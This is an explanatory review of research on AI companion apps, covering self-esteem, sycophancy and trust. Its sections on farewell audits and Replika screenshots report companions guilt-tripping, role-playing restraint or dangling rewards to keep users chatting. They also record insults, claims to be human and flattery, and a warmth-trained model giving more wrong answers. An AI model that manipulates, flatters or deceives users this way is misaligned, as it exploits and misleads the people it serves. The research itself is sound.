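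Users of companions may compare themselves with the AI on traits other than competence. A woman who has lost her temper with her children, for example, might compare herself with a companion that never seems tired or cross. The survey asked about competence, so it would have missed such comparisons even if many participants had made them.

### Replacement of human approval

If an AI's criticism carries less weight than a person's, its approval may too. Raveendhran and Foulk argue that people fear an AI's judgement less because they assume it has no social motives. By the same reasoning, a man whose companion calls him good company may reflect that it would tell anyone the same. If he has given up the pub quiz to talk to it, he has replaced other people's approval with approval that carries less weight.

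Expectations can change, however. Raveendhran and Foulk also had 499 people talk to the same chatbot about a bad encounter, telling half of them that it was a trained hotline worker. Those who knew it was an AI were more likely to find it more empathetic than they had expected, rating it 71.9 on a scale where 50 meant "as expected", against 65.5 for the supposed hotline worker. If an AI keeps exceeding a user's expectations over a year, she may start to care what it thinks of her.

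*Effectiveness of an Empathic Chatbot in Combating Adverse Effects of Social Exclusion* (de Gennaro, Krumhuber and Lucas, 2020) came close to testing whether a chatbot can restore self-esteem after other people have lowered it. In the study, 128 people used a fake social network where their own profile received one "like" and the other profiles received four on average. Half then talked about the experience with a chatbot called Rose, which offered sympathy. The rest answered questions about it and received only replies such as "Thank you for your feedback".

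People who talked to Rose ended up in a better mood, but the team did not measure self-esteem. They cite an earlier study in which chatting online with a stranger after being excluded improved both mood and self-esteem, compared with playing a computer game alone. Talking to a stranger might therefore restore self-esteem while talking to a chatbot only improves mood. Rose was also a much simpler program than a modern companion, and participants mostly chose their replies from menus.

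AI can lower self-esteem in this way only if it also takes the place of people. In the French trial by Fréget and colleagues, daily personal conversations with AI reduced the time people spent with friends and family. The researchers reported results for loneliness, life satisfaction and depression, but not self-esteem, so it is unclear whether participants also thought less of themselves.

*Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which Shaphali Gupta and colleagues asked 167 students to read about a conversation with either an emotionally perceptive chatbot or a robotic one. The perceptive chatbot raised students' "psychological well-being", which includes self-esteem, positive emotions and a sense of purpose, but lowered their social well-being. The psychological well-being score combines several measures,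 so it does not show whether self-esteem itself rose. If it did, that would count against the idea that AI companions lower self-esteem by weakening offline relationships. The students also only imagined the conversation, so the experiment could not measure the effects of spending less time with friends.

### Flattery

*Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (Rathje and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on desirable traits such as intelligence and empathy. Although any one person who thinks she is cleverer than average may be right, a short chat does not make people cleverer, so if a randomly chosen group rates itself more highly afterwards, the chat has inflated its self-assessment.

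People generally discount compliments from someone who is obviously trying to please them, but the participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased, which may be why the flattery worked. It may work less well over months, once a user notices that the chatbot praises all her ideas.

Self-esteem is a person's overall sense of worth, which can differ from how they assess their own particular traits. A surgeon can know that she is among the best in her hospital and still feel worthless. The experiments show that flattery changes how people assess particular traits, but not whether it changes their self-esteem. Kirk and colleagues could have helped to answer that question, because their warmer chatbots were also much more sycophantic, but their measures of health did not include self-esteem.

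Even if flattery raises self-esteem, the gain may be fragile. Suppose a companion tells a man that his first novel is ready for publication, and then twenty literary agents turn it down. An honest reader might have hurt his feelings earlier, but would have left him better prepared for the rejections. To detect this kind of harm, researchers would have to follow people until they received outside feedback, so a single session would not be enough.

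### Five evenings with ChatGPT

Ho and colleagues compared friendly conversation with writing a journal. The 52 participants were students in Singapore with an average age of 21, and more than four-fifths were women. For five evenings they talked to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes, after giving it a standard instruction to be friendly. For another five evenings they wrote about anything they liked in a document. About half did the journal first. A weekend separated the two activities, and everyone filled in the Rosenberg scale at the end of each week.

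Each student did both tasks, so the team could compare the same student's scores after each one. On a scale from 1 to 4, average self-esteem was 2.63 after the week with ChatGPT and 2.72 after the week of journaling. The questionnaire has ten statements, so a difference of 0.09 is about equal to changing one answer by one step.

Ho and colleagues report an effect size of d = −0.29, which measures the average difference relative to how much that difference varied from student to student. The average difference was only about 0.17 standard deviations of the students' self-esteem scores. The p-value was 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

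The team also calculated a Bayes factor of 1.06, meaning that the results were 1.06 times as probable if the two tasks differed in their effect on self-esteem as if they did not. A reader who initially thought the two possibilities were equally likely should now put the chance of a difference at about 51% (1.06 ÷ 2.06), so the experiment provides almost no evidence either way.

The number of tests is another reason for doubt. Self-esteem was one of ten exploratory outcomes, along with loneliness, stress, sleep and others, and the only one with a significant difference. If neither task had any effect, each test would still have a 5% chance of a false positive. For ten independent tests, the chance of at least one is:

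1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.40

The outcomes were not fully independent, since stressed students tend to sleep badly, so the true chance is probably somewhat lower than 40%. A common correction for ten tests would require a p-value below 0.005, and 0.045 is well above that. Ho and colleagues say that others should replicate the result before anyone draws firm conclusions.

Even if the difference is real, it does not show that ChatGPT lowered anyone's self-esteem. The team took no measurements before the experiment, so journaling may have raised self-esteem from 2.63 to 2.72 while ChatGPT left it unchanged. The researchers suggest that journaling helps people reflect on themselves, whereas a chatbot keeps them busy responding to prompts. In that case, the result would be evidence that journaling is good for self-esteem. Ho and colleagues report a "significant reduction" after talking to the AI, but they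 could not observe a change without earlier measurements.

The experiment is more informative about whether feeling understood by an AI raises self-esteem. After the week with ChatGPT, students rated AI as much more empathetic than they did after journaling (67.8 against 51.6 out of 100), but they did not feel any better about themselves. This may be because they felt no more understood or cared for by other people, which is what matters for self-esteem if sociometer theory is right.

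These students were probably not attached to ChatGPT. Their scores for dependence on AI were almost the same after both weeks, and five minutes a night for five nights is not much time to form a bond. The study may also have missed some of the keenest and least keen users, because 34 of the 86 people who signed up dropped out or failed to follow the instructions.

### Low self-esteem among users

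Surveys more consistently link low self-esteem to heavy or intimate use of chatbots. For *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use*, Yao, Qi and colleagues (2025) surveyed 563 adults, mostly young and well educated, who had used a chatbot. They measured problematic use with five statements adapted from a social media addiction scale, such as "I tried to cut down on the use of AI chatbots but failed". People with lower self-esteem tended to score higher, with a correlation of −0.45.

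The team proposed that low self-esteem leads to problematic use partly through social anxiety and partly through escapism, the wish to forget one's troubles. They added "flow", the state of being so absorbed in an activity that time seems to vanish. To estimate how much of the link runs along each path, they multiplied the strengths of its steps. Each number is the change in standard deviations that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in the step before:

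through social anxiety: −0.485 × 0.149 = −0.072

through escapism: −0.229 × 0.225 = −0.052

through flow: −0.146 × 0.221 = −0.032

through escapism and then flow: −0.229 × 0.448 × 0.221 = −0.023

Together, the indirect effects come to −0.179, about two-fifths of the total link between self-esteem and problematic use. None of the factors the team measured accounts for the remaining −0.276. Social anxiety is closely tied to low self-esteem but only weakly to problematic use, so it explains less of the link than one might expect.

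The multiplication is only as reliable as the assumed order of events. It would work just as well if heavy use had made people more escapist. One of the questions on escapism asked people whether chatbots help them forget about troubles and pressures. Someone who already uses a chatbot for five hours a day is likely to say yes, whatever led them to start.

*Multi-Domain Self-Esteem Profiles Associated with Adolescent Engagement with Conversational AI* (Vorac, Schmidtova and colleagues, 2026) had a far larger sample, 42,772 Czech pupils aged 13 to 17. The pupils completed the Hare Self-Esteem Scale, which has separate questions about how valued young people feel at home, at school and among their peers. A statistical method then grouped pupils with similar answers, and the best solution had three groups, with high, moderate and low self-esteem.

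| Share of pupils who said that | High self-esteem | Moderate | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| They had chatted with AI the way they would with a friend | 25% | 30% | 43% |
| An AI could take the place of friends | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| They had told AI something they were ashamed to tell others | 8% | 11% | 20% |
| AI helps when they feel lonely or sad | 6% | 9% | 17% |
| They had practised talking to a partner with AI | 16% | 19% | 25% |

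The pattern is consistent, but talking to AI as a friend does not reliably indicate that a particular teenager has low self-esteem. Because the low group made up only 30% of the sample, about 60% of the pupils who had talked to AI as a friend were in the other two groups. The groups were also not clearly separated. The method's certainty score was 0.51, where 1 would mean that every pupil clearly belonged to one group.

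The high and low groups differed most in how valued they felt at home (medians of 3.83 and 2.50 out of 4) and much less in how valued they felt by their peers (2.83 and 2.33). This may be partly because answers about home varied more in general. Still, the difference suggests that a teenager who confides in an AI may be missing a parent's attention as much as a friend's.

Based on median scores, pupils with low self-esteem also reported twice as many symptoms of anxiety and depression as those with high self-esteem. Vorac and colleagues did not adjust for this when comparing the groups' AI use, so some of the difference may have more to do with distress than with self-esteem.

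### Cause, effect or both

Low self-esteem could easily lead people to chatbots. People who expect others to find them dull have good reason to prefer a listener whose opinion they don't fear. For many adults, the low self-esteem probably came first, because trait self-esteem is fairly stable and chatbots that can hold a good conversation became common only in the 2020s.

Chatbot use could still leave a user's self-esteem lower than it would have been, and low self-esteem could in turn lead to more chatbot use. A fifteen-year-old boy who believes his classmates dislike him might spend lunch talking to an AI. Nobody then gets the chance to invite him to sit with them, and by summer he is even surer that nobody wants to. Chatbot use could also raise self-esteem. A girl who has practised asking someone out with a chatbot may find the courage to do it, and feel better about herself if the answer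 is yes. Both would have reported low self-esteem and AI use in the Czech survey.

Folk and Dunn surveyed the same people repeatedly over a year to test whether isolation or chatbot use came first. The same method would work for self-esteem, but the Chinese and Czech teams surveyed each person only once.

A randomised trial would be better still, and Guingrich and Graziano have already collected data from one. They assigned people to three weeks of either Replika or word games, and gave them the Rosenberg self-esteem scale at the start and again each week. Their published results do not compare the two groups' self-esteem, but they have made the data public, so anyone could do so. With 155 people, though, the comparison would probably miss a small effect.

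The researchers used self-esteem to predict who would see Replika as human-like. In one model, participants who began with lower self-esteem saw it as more human-like. But that model used 20 of 29 possible predictors to explain the answers of only 78 people, and with so many predictors some will fit by luck. A stricter model, which penalises extra predictors, dropped self-esteem. The researchers also classed 31 Replika users as vulnerable based on low self-esteem, loneliness, poor mental health and similar traits. These users reported no greater effect on their social lives than the others did.

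### Users who are already attached

The most favourable evidence comes from people who had chosen a companion and kept it. In their earlier survey, Guingrich and Graziano asked 82 regular Replika users how the relationship had affected their self-esteem, from 1 (very harmful) to 7 (very helpful). The average answer was 5.57, higher than for their social interactions (5.16) or their relationships with family and friends (4.84). When 135 people who did not use a companion were asked the same questions about an imagined one, they expected harm.

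Non-users may well be too pessimistic about companions because they have never tried one. But the users came from an online Replika forum, where people who felt worse after using their companion were unlikely to stay. Users' own accounts are also open to some doubt, because a standard questionnaire in the word-game trial did not confirm the social benefits that some Replika users reported. Users could similarly overestimate the benefits to their self-esteem.

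A favourable average result does not show how any gain in self-esteem came about. Users might feel better because the companion flatters them, because they feel accepted, or because practice in talking has helped them get on better with people. The gain would probably last longer in the third case, since it would not depend on the companion.

Experiments have tested rejection by a machine and flattery by a chatbot, but only on people who had just encountered the machine. A survey has looked for unfavourable comparison among users of AI tools, but there was no sign that any of them were attached to the tools. Studies have tested only parts of the idea that companions replace human approval, and none has tested insults from a companion. Researchers cannot ethically have a loved companion insult or abandon someone. But companies change their companions' manner in updates, and a team could measure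 the effect of losing a companion's warmth or praise by giving users the Rosenberg scale before and after such a change.

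## What companions say: chat logs and app audits

A chat log containing the message "I exist solely for you, remember?" proves that an app generated those words, but not that anyone at the company wanted it to generate them, or that they affected the user. People who accuse companions of manipulation often treat such a message as proof of both.

*CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship* (Lindahl, 2026) explains that conversations with chatbots are usually private, so researchers have much less to work with than they do for social media. A team at Carnegie Mellon University is therefore reading court documents and having AI systems play the part of users. Other teams have posed as users themselves, gathered screenshots from forums or asked people to donate their chats.

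### Saying goodbye to six apps

Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) reports that 11% to 20% of users, depending on the data set, say goodbye to a companion before closing the app. On some apps, more than half do so after long conversations. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, which gives the app a chance to delay them.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Uğuralp, 2025) draws on 1,200 replies to goodbyes, 200 from each of six apps. A language model played the user. It opened with a question or a casual remark and chatted until the app had replied four times. The researchers then sent a stock farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now", and saved the reply. They used a new account or a fresh conversation each time so earlier chats could not affect the reply.

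Two of the researchers sorted the replies into six tactics. "Premature exit" makes users feel that they are leaving too soon. "Emotional neglect" sounds needy and induces guilt by implying that leaving will hurt the companion. "Fear of missing out" offers a reward for staying, such as a selfie the user has not seen. In the other three, the companion presses the user with questions, carries on as if the user had not said goodbye, or role-plays physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm.

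The researchers found at least one tactic in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none in replies from Flourish, an app designed for mental health and well-being.

The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the five apps other than Flourish (374 of 1,000 replies). Including Flourish would lower it to 31%. Some reports give 43%, which seems to come from an earlier version of the paper. Excluding both Flourish and Chai from the published counts also gives 43% (347 of 800 replies), though this may be a coincidence.

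Some of these replies are milder than the word "manipulation" suggests. About a third of the manipulative ones included a premature-exit message such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say out of politeness. If premature-exit messages and pressing questions don't count, between 17% and 20% of the five apps' replies still used another tactic, with the exact figure uncertain because some replies combined several. Most people also leave without saying goodbye. If 11% to 20% of departures include a goodbye, and real users get the same replies as the simulated ones, only about 4% to 7% of departures would get a manipulative reply.

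### Staying after goodbye

The team then tested whether such replies keep people in a chat. In the main experiment, 1,161 adults talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then had to send a goodbye. Jessie replied with either a kind farewell or one of five tactics, randomly assigned. Participants could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

People who received the kind farewell sent an average of 0.23 further messages, while those who heard that Jessie wanted "to say one more thing" sent 3.60. The increase of 3.37 messages is more than 14 times 0.23, which is evidently the source of the claim that manipulation boosts engagement "up to 14x". The multiple is large mainly because people who received the kind farewell wrote so little. The increase amounts to three or four messages of about five words each and an extra 82 seconds in the chat.

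All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the kind farewell did. But unlike the kind farewell, which closed the conversation, they also gave users something to answer. A harmless question, such as whether the user had enjoyed the chat, might also have produced another message or two. The experiment didn't test one, so we can't separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of leaving a conversation unfinished.

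### Curiosity, anger and politeness

Participants also rated how the reply made them feel, and the team estimated how much of the effect each feeling explained. Angrier people wrote more messages and more words under every tactic but did not stay longer, which suggests they were protesting briefly. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for Jessie's "one more thing". Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained any of the increase.

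In a follow-up experiment with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" message raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 out of 100, but enjoyment stayed at about 57. People can therefore stay in a chat longer without enjoying it more, and a company that treats extra minutes as a sign of satisfaction may be mistaken.

However, curiosity seems to explain only a small part of the effect. In the follow-up, it accounted for six or seven extra seconds, whereas the same tactic had added 82 seconds in the main experiment. The questionnaire may have measured curiosity poorly, or people may have stayed for other reasons.

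One of those reasons was probably politeness, which the questionnaire did not cover. The researchers read 250 conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About 43% of these people were polite, 31% were curious and 15% were annoyed. Three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Not everyone was gentle, and one person told Jessie, "you're going to stop existing lol". But some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later, which fits the theory that people apply social rules to machines out of habit.

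### Whether the tactics need attachment

These tactics worked on people who had started talking to Jessie only a few minutes earlier and had no attachment to it. In the follow-up experiment, the "one more thing" message worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. De Freitas told the Harvard Gazette that nobody should feel immune to such tactics.

Ten extra minutes of conversation is a weak test of whether attachment makes people more susceptible. The follow-up also used only the tactic that relies on curiosity, which a stranger can arouse as easily as a friend. Guilt may depend more on closeness, as De Freitas's team expected. A woman who has confided in a companion every night for a year might find "I need you" much harder to ignore than someone paid to chat with it once. So the experiments show that a companion's messages can change what people do for a minute or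 two, but not that attachment makes this possible.

### The cost to the company

In another experiment, 1,137 American adults read a single goodbye to an imaginary app and the app's reply. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines those ratings with results from the audit and the main experiment.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to stop using the app |
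|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral or kind farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Fear of missing out | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressure to respond | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Premature exit | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Messages that use guilt or restraint appear to be bad for business. They kept people in the app for less time than the "one more thing" message, which plays on fear of missing out, and made them much more inclined to leave for good. They also made people more likely to warn others about the app and to say that the company deserved to be sued. Fear of missing out did not measurably increase any of these reactions, so a company guided only by these results would stop using guilt and restraint but keep using fear of missing out.

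In *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026), De Freitas said that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. His own data are a little more encouraging, because participants rated the "one more thing" message as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, though they didn't hold it against the company. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, adds that people who suspect manipulation are less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity. None of this shows what paying customers would do, since reading one exchange from an imaginary app is very different from cancelling a companion you've had for two years.

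### What Replika users shared

The farewell audit covers one moment in a conversation. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a broader range of harmful messages in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, based on screenshots that Replika users posted on Reddit between March 2017 and March 2023. They used software to extract 35,390 text excerpts from 10,149 users. Two researchers read 2,000 of these and identified 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, which fall into six categories. A language model, GPT-4o, classified the remaining excerpts.

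| Category | Share of harmful cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment and violence | 34.3% | Unwanted sexual advances; role-played assaults |
| Relational transgression | 25.9% | Dismissing the user's feelings; control; "infidelity" |
| Misinformation | 18.7% | Factual errors; claims to be human |
| Verbal abuse and hate | 9.4% | Insults; prejudice against groups |
| Substance abuse and self-harm | 7.4% | Encouraging drug use; making light of suicide |
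| Privacy violations | 4.1% | Suggesting that the AI is watching the user |

There were 658 cases of abusive language aimed at users or others. Messages included "You're worthless" and "You can't even get a girlfriend". When one user asked what Replika had learned about them, it replied that they were a failure. Experiments on self-esteem have not included insults like these. Zhang, Li and colleagues write that such messages damage users' self-concept, but they did not measure it. Some users swore back, which is good evidence that they were angry at the time but does not show whether they thought less of themselves the next day.

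The 1,931 cases of misinformation range from trivial to dangerous. Replika told one user that the French Open was a golf tournament, and other messages repeated conspiracy theories about COVID-19 and vaccines. The category also includes false statements about Replika itself, such as "I don't feel like an AI anymore" or a claim to be pregnant. These may matter more for attachment because they encourage the user to think of Replika as a person. After reading that Replika felt trapped, one user asked how self-aware it was. But a user who starts a story about having a baby with a companion is not misled when it plays along, and the published total does not separate such cases from real deception.

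### Why screenshots cannot show how common harm is

GPT-4o and the human coders together classed 29.3% of the excerpts as harmful. People choose what to post, and are more likely to post something shocking or funny than an ordinary chat about dinner, so this figure is not a reliable estimate of the share of all Replika conversations that were harmful.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose that one in every 1,000 exchanges is harmful, and that users post 4% of the harmful ones but only 0.01% of the others. Out of a million exchanges:

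harmful and posted: 1,000 × 0.04 = 40

harmless and posted: 999,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 100

Harmful exchanges would then make up 29% of the posts but only 0.1% of the conversations. Posts can also underrepresent harmful exchanges, since someone whom a companion has humiliated may not want strangers to read about it.

Even as a share of what people posted, 29.3% is probably too high. The human coders found harm in 454 of their 2,000 randomly chosen excerpts, or 22.7%, so the model evidently had a lower threshold for labeling an excerpt harmful. Users also provoked some of the messages, for example in a popular challenge to give Replika a virtual weapon and see what happened. All the excerpts predate spring 2023, so they are poor evidence about today's language models.

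The screenshots prove that a leading companion app produced these messages, including many that nobody would have thought to test for. They also complement the farewell audit. Manipulation accounts for only 365 of the Replika cases, about 1% of all excerpts, whereas the audit found it in 31% of Replika's replies to goodbyes. The two figures are compatible because the screenshots cover every kind of conversation, while the audit targeted the moment when manipulation was most likely.

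### Whether anyone intended it

A manipulative message can arise without anyone planning it. The cause could be training for engagement or training on fiction about jealous lovers, as Knox and colleagues suggested of possessive companions. The auditors picked popular Character.AI characters at random, so some of the clinging may have come from the users who wrote those characters. A company could also instruct its model to discourage people from leaving, and the resulting messages might be identical.

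De Freitas's team leave open which of these explanations is right and whether the designers know how common the tactics are. Flourish showed none of the tactics, so a companion app can do without them. This does not prove that the other companies chose them, because Flourish has a different purpose and may also use a different model or training.

Some of the Replika excerpts more obviously serve a commercial purpose. In one, Replika asked for a necklace even though the user had just bought it a new outfit and could not afford the necklace. Such a request could help a company sell virtual jewellery, but a character in a romance might also make it. An investigator would need the company's written instructions to the model, its test results or its internal messages to establish whether the company intended this behaviour. Those records might also show whether managers learned about the pattern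 and decided to keep it.

Zhang, Li and colleagues classify an AI's role in harmful behaviour by who started it and how directly the AI took part, without judging the AI's motives. An AI that insults a user unprompted is a "perpetrator", and one that suggests taking drugs is an "instigator". If the user starts the behaviour, an AI that joins in is a "facilitator" and one that only approves is an "enabler". These roles help developers decide what to fix, since an enabler needs to disagree more often and a perpetrator needs to stop generating abuse. But the terms normally describe people with motives, and the logs contain no evidence that the AI has any.

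### Signs of overreliance in donated chats

Chat logs come closest to showing that a companion has affected a user when the user describes the effect. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in 114 transcripts donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, after excluding transcripts that were only role-play. Like the Character.AI users who donated chats to an earlier survey, these users chose to share their conversations and may not be typical.

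The team coded the users' side of the conversation against two lists. The first has 14 behaviours related to "emotional overreliance", meaning reliance that is compulsive or exclusive, or that weakens a person's autonomy. The second has 35 harms to the user, to a particular relationship or to the user's wider social life. Coders recorded a harm only if the transcript linked it to the AI, so sadness about a lost job did not count.

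At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63% of transcripts, but that doesn't mean 63% of users were overreliant. The most widespread behaviour was treating the AI as a genuine companion, for example by asking about its life, and the most frequent was sharing private matters, and many contented users do both. Emotional dependence on the AI appeared in 16 transcripts (14%), and in five the user said they had no need to talk to other people. Five transcripts contained 61% of the messages that showed any of the 14 behaviours.

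Harms appeared in 12 transcripts (10.5%). The most common harm was negative emotions, with 37 instances, followed by dependency with 19. Coders recorded emotional dependence 178 times but found it together with negative emotions only ten times. They found it together with the harm they called dependency 11 times, which is less informative because the two labels describe much the same thing.

It is difficult to decide what counts as harm in individual cases. One user was hurt that her companion no longer sent her poems and flowers, and wrote that it no longer seemed to care whether she came back. Her distress was clearly about the AI. Another user was upset by a chatbot's sensible suggestion that she see a therapist, because she could not afford one. One of the 12 transcripts was about a fictional break-up, so some of the apparent harm in it may have been part of the story.

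### How well software can detect overreliance

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether language models could detect the 14 behaviours. They scored each detector with F1, which combines the share of real cases found with the share of alerts that are correct, where 1 is perfect. For 12 of the behaviours, at least one detector scored 0.70 or more. The best detector of emotional dependence scored 0.78. Every detector failed on two of the clearest warning signs, compulsive return to the app and having no need for other people, but the transcripts contained only six examples of the two combined.

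These scores would be lower in everyday use, because the researchers tested the detectors on sets in which one message in five was a real case, while only about one message in 71 in the transcripts showed emotional dependence. Suppose a detector finds 78% of the real cases in the test, and 78% of its alerts are correct. For every 100 real cases, the test includes 400 other messages. The detector would find 78 of the real cases and raise false alarms on 22 of the other messages, or 5.5% of them.

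In the transcripts, 100 real cases come with about 7,050 other messages. At the same rate, the detector would raise about 388 false alarms:

share of alerts that are correct = 78 ÷ (78 + 388) = 17%

The true figure might be somewhat better, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult messages in the test. Still, a company that interrupted users after every alert would mostly interrupt the wrong people. Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend looking for recurring patterns and responding gently, for example by asking users for their own view before offering advice.

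### What developers report

Developers hold the logs of their own services, so they can study far more people than any outside researcher. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.03% of messages, showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The company was looking for exclusive attachment at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations, which is closer to emotional dependence than to fondness. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time:

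800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000 people

An estimate of something so rare is sensitive to small errors. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, those errors would account for 800,000 of the 1.2 million. The method could also have missed people who depend on ChatGPT but never reveal it in their chats.

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude were "affective", meaning that people were seeking things like personal advice, coaching, counselling or company. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Both figures are shares of conversations rather than people, and they classify conversations by purpose without measuring whether users rely on Claude. They therefore cannot be compared with OpenAI's figure to work out which chatbot has more dependent users.

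## Experiments on trust, false claims and behaviour

A false claim from a companion does damage only if the user believes it and acts on it. A chatbot that developers have made warm enough for users to love might produce more false claims, and an attached user might be more likely to believe those claims and act on them. Researchers have tested these links separately, mostly with people who had no bond with the AI.

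### Whether warmth makes a model less accurate

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five language models to be warmer and checked whether they made more mistakes. GPT-4o first rewrote 3,667 replies from real ChatGPT conversations with more empathy, informality and validation, under instructions to keep the facts the same. The team then trained the models further on the rewritten replies. Because only the manner of the replies was meant to change, any loss of accuracy should have come from that change.

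The original and warm versions answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories. The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the test. Warmth raised the error rate by an average of 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is larger than any of these averages and presumably describes the worst combinations of model and question.

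In a summary, the Oxford Internet Institute (2026) gives the example of a popular hoax that coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models dismiss the claim, but a warm one might call coughing "an interesting response".

The team also added a personal remark to each question. The warm models were least reliable when the user mentioned feeling sad, which widened the gap between them and the original models from 7.4 points to 11.9. Remarks that expressed closeness to the AI, the nearest to attachment, made no significant difference, and remarks that expressed admiration for it narrowed the gap to 5.2 points. In practice, sadness and attachment may often occur together, since attached users are thought to turn to a companion when they are upset. A single affectionate remark is also a weak test of how a year-long relationship would affect a model's answers.

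Both versions made more errors when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate rose more, to 11 percentage points above that of the originals. When the user also expressed an emotion, the gap was 12.1 points.

### Why the errors probably come from warmth

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on replies that GPT-4o had rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals and did about as well on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only those standard tests could easily miss the warm models'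 extra errors.

Warm replies were shorter, and short replies contained slightly more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the average effect from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

The researchers suggest that models learn the trade-off from human writing. Friends tell white lies and soften bad news, so a model that learns a kind manner from such text may also learn a reluctance to contradict. Kirk and colleagues made a model warmer by a different method, adding a steering vector, and its sycophancy also rose sharply, so the result is less likely to be specific to one technique.

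How much this affects companion apps is less clear. Many apps create a persona by instructing a model to be warm, which had a smaller and less consistent effect than training it to be warm. All five models date from 2024, and developers may have become better at combining warmth with accuracy since then. Ibrahim and colleagues propose training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, though they did not test this. They also point out that real messages may rarely combine a sad remark with a factual question. A user who writes "I've felt awful since Mum died. Can I take these two pills together?" would be at risk, but nobody has counted how many people write such messages.

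### Believing an adviser that is always wrong

An inaccurate companion would do less harm if users learned to distrust it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people do. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, probability, logic and general facts, and said how confident they were. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. The researchers had secretly told the adviser which answer to defend.

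Over the first four conversations, the adviser established a track record by defending the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant.

People who are unsure may change their answer without any persuasion, so the team calculated how often this would happen by chance. If c is a participant's confidence, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty:

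chance of switching = (1 − c) ÷ 2

In the first experiment, 123 students found out the correct answer after each conversation with an adviser. In the final conversation, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of them. The one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%, even though the students had noticed its errors and rated it 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. Their average confidence on the final question was only 0.21, so about 40% would have switched anyway.

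In the second experiment, 128 other students had the same conversations without learning the correct answers. The adviser that had been wrong all four times then persuaded 89% of them, and the one that had always been right persuaded 90%.

Those students had little idea of the answer, so it was reasonable to defer to somebody who seemed to know. The third experiment was a harder test of the adviser. In the final conversation, the AI argued for the wrong answer to the question that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (0.95 on average). The table shows how many participants switched to the wrong answer; only about 3% would have done so by chance.

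| What participants had learned | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Nothing about the correct answers | 38% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The main finding is that participants became wary of the bad adviser only when somebody else showed them its mistakes. Users of companions rarely get such corrections. If a companion tells a woman that her sister resents her, nobody will show her afterwards whether that was true, and if she responds by treating her sister coldly, the sister may start to act resentfully.

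### How little trust depends on a relationship

In their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same task. GPT-5 persuaded people 83% of the time, while the human advisers did so 65% of the time. The AI was already ahead in the first conversation, before either adviser had a track record. The team did not tell participants whether their adviser was a human or an AI, but 94% of those who had talked to the AI correctly identified it as one afterwards.

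Trust in the AI was already high, so a good track record raised it only modestly, while mistakes lowered it. These participants believed the AI within a couple of minutes, which casts doubt on the idea that users must grow fond of an AI before they believe what it tells them. Because most people were already persuaded, an experiment on such questions could hardly detect any extra trust that came from attachment.

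Flattery may have helped. When participants disagreed with the AI at first, the odds of success were about 2.5 times as high if its opening message flattered them, after the team adjusted for participants' starting positions. But the researchers did not randomise flattery, so something else about those conversations could explain the link. Flattery was also not essential, as GPT-5 persuaded most people while flattering them in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for the older GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

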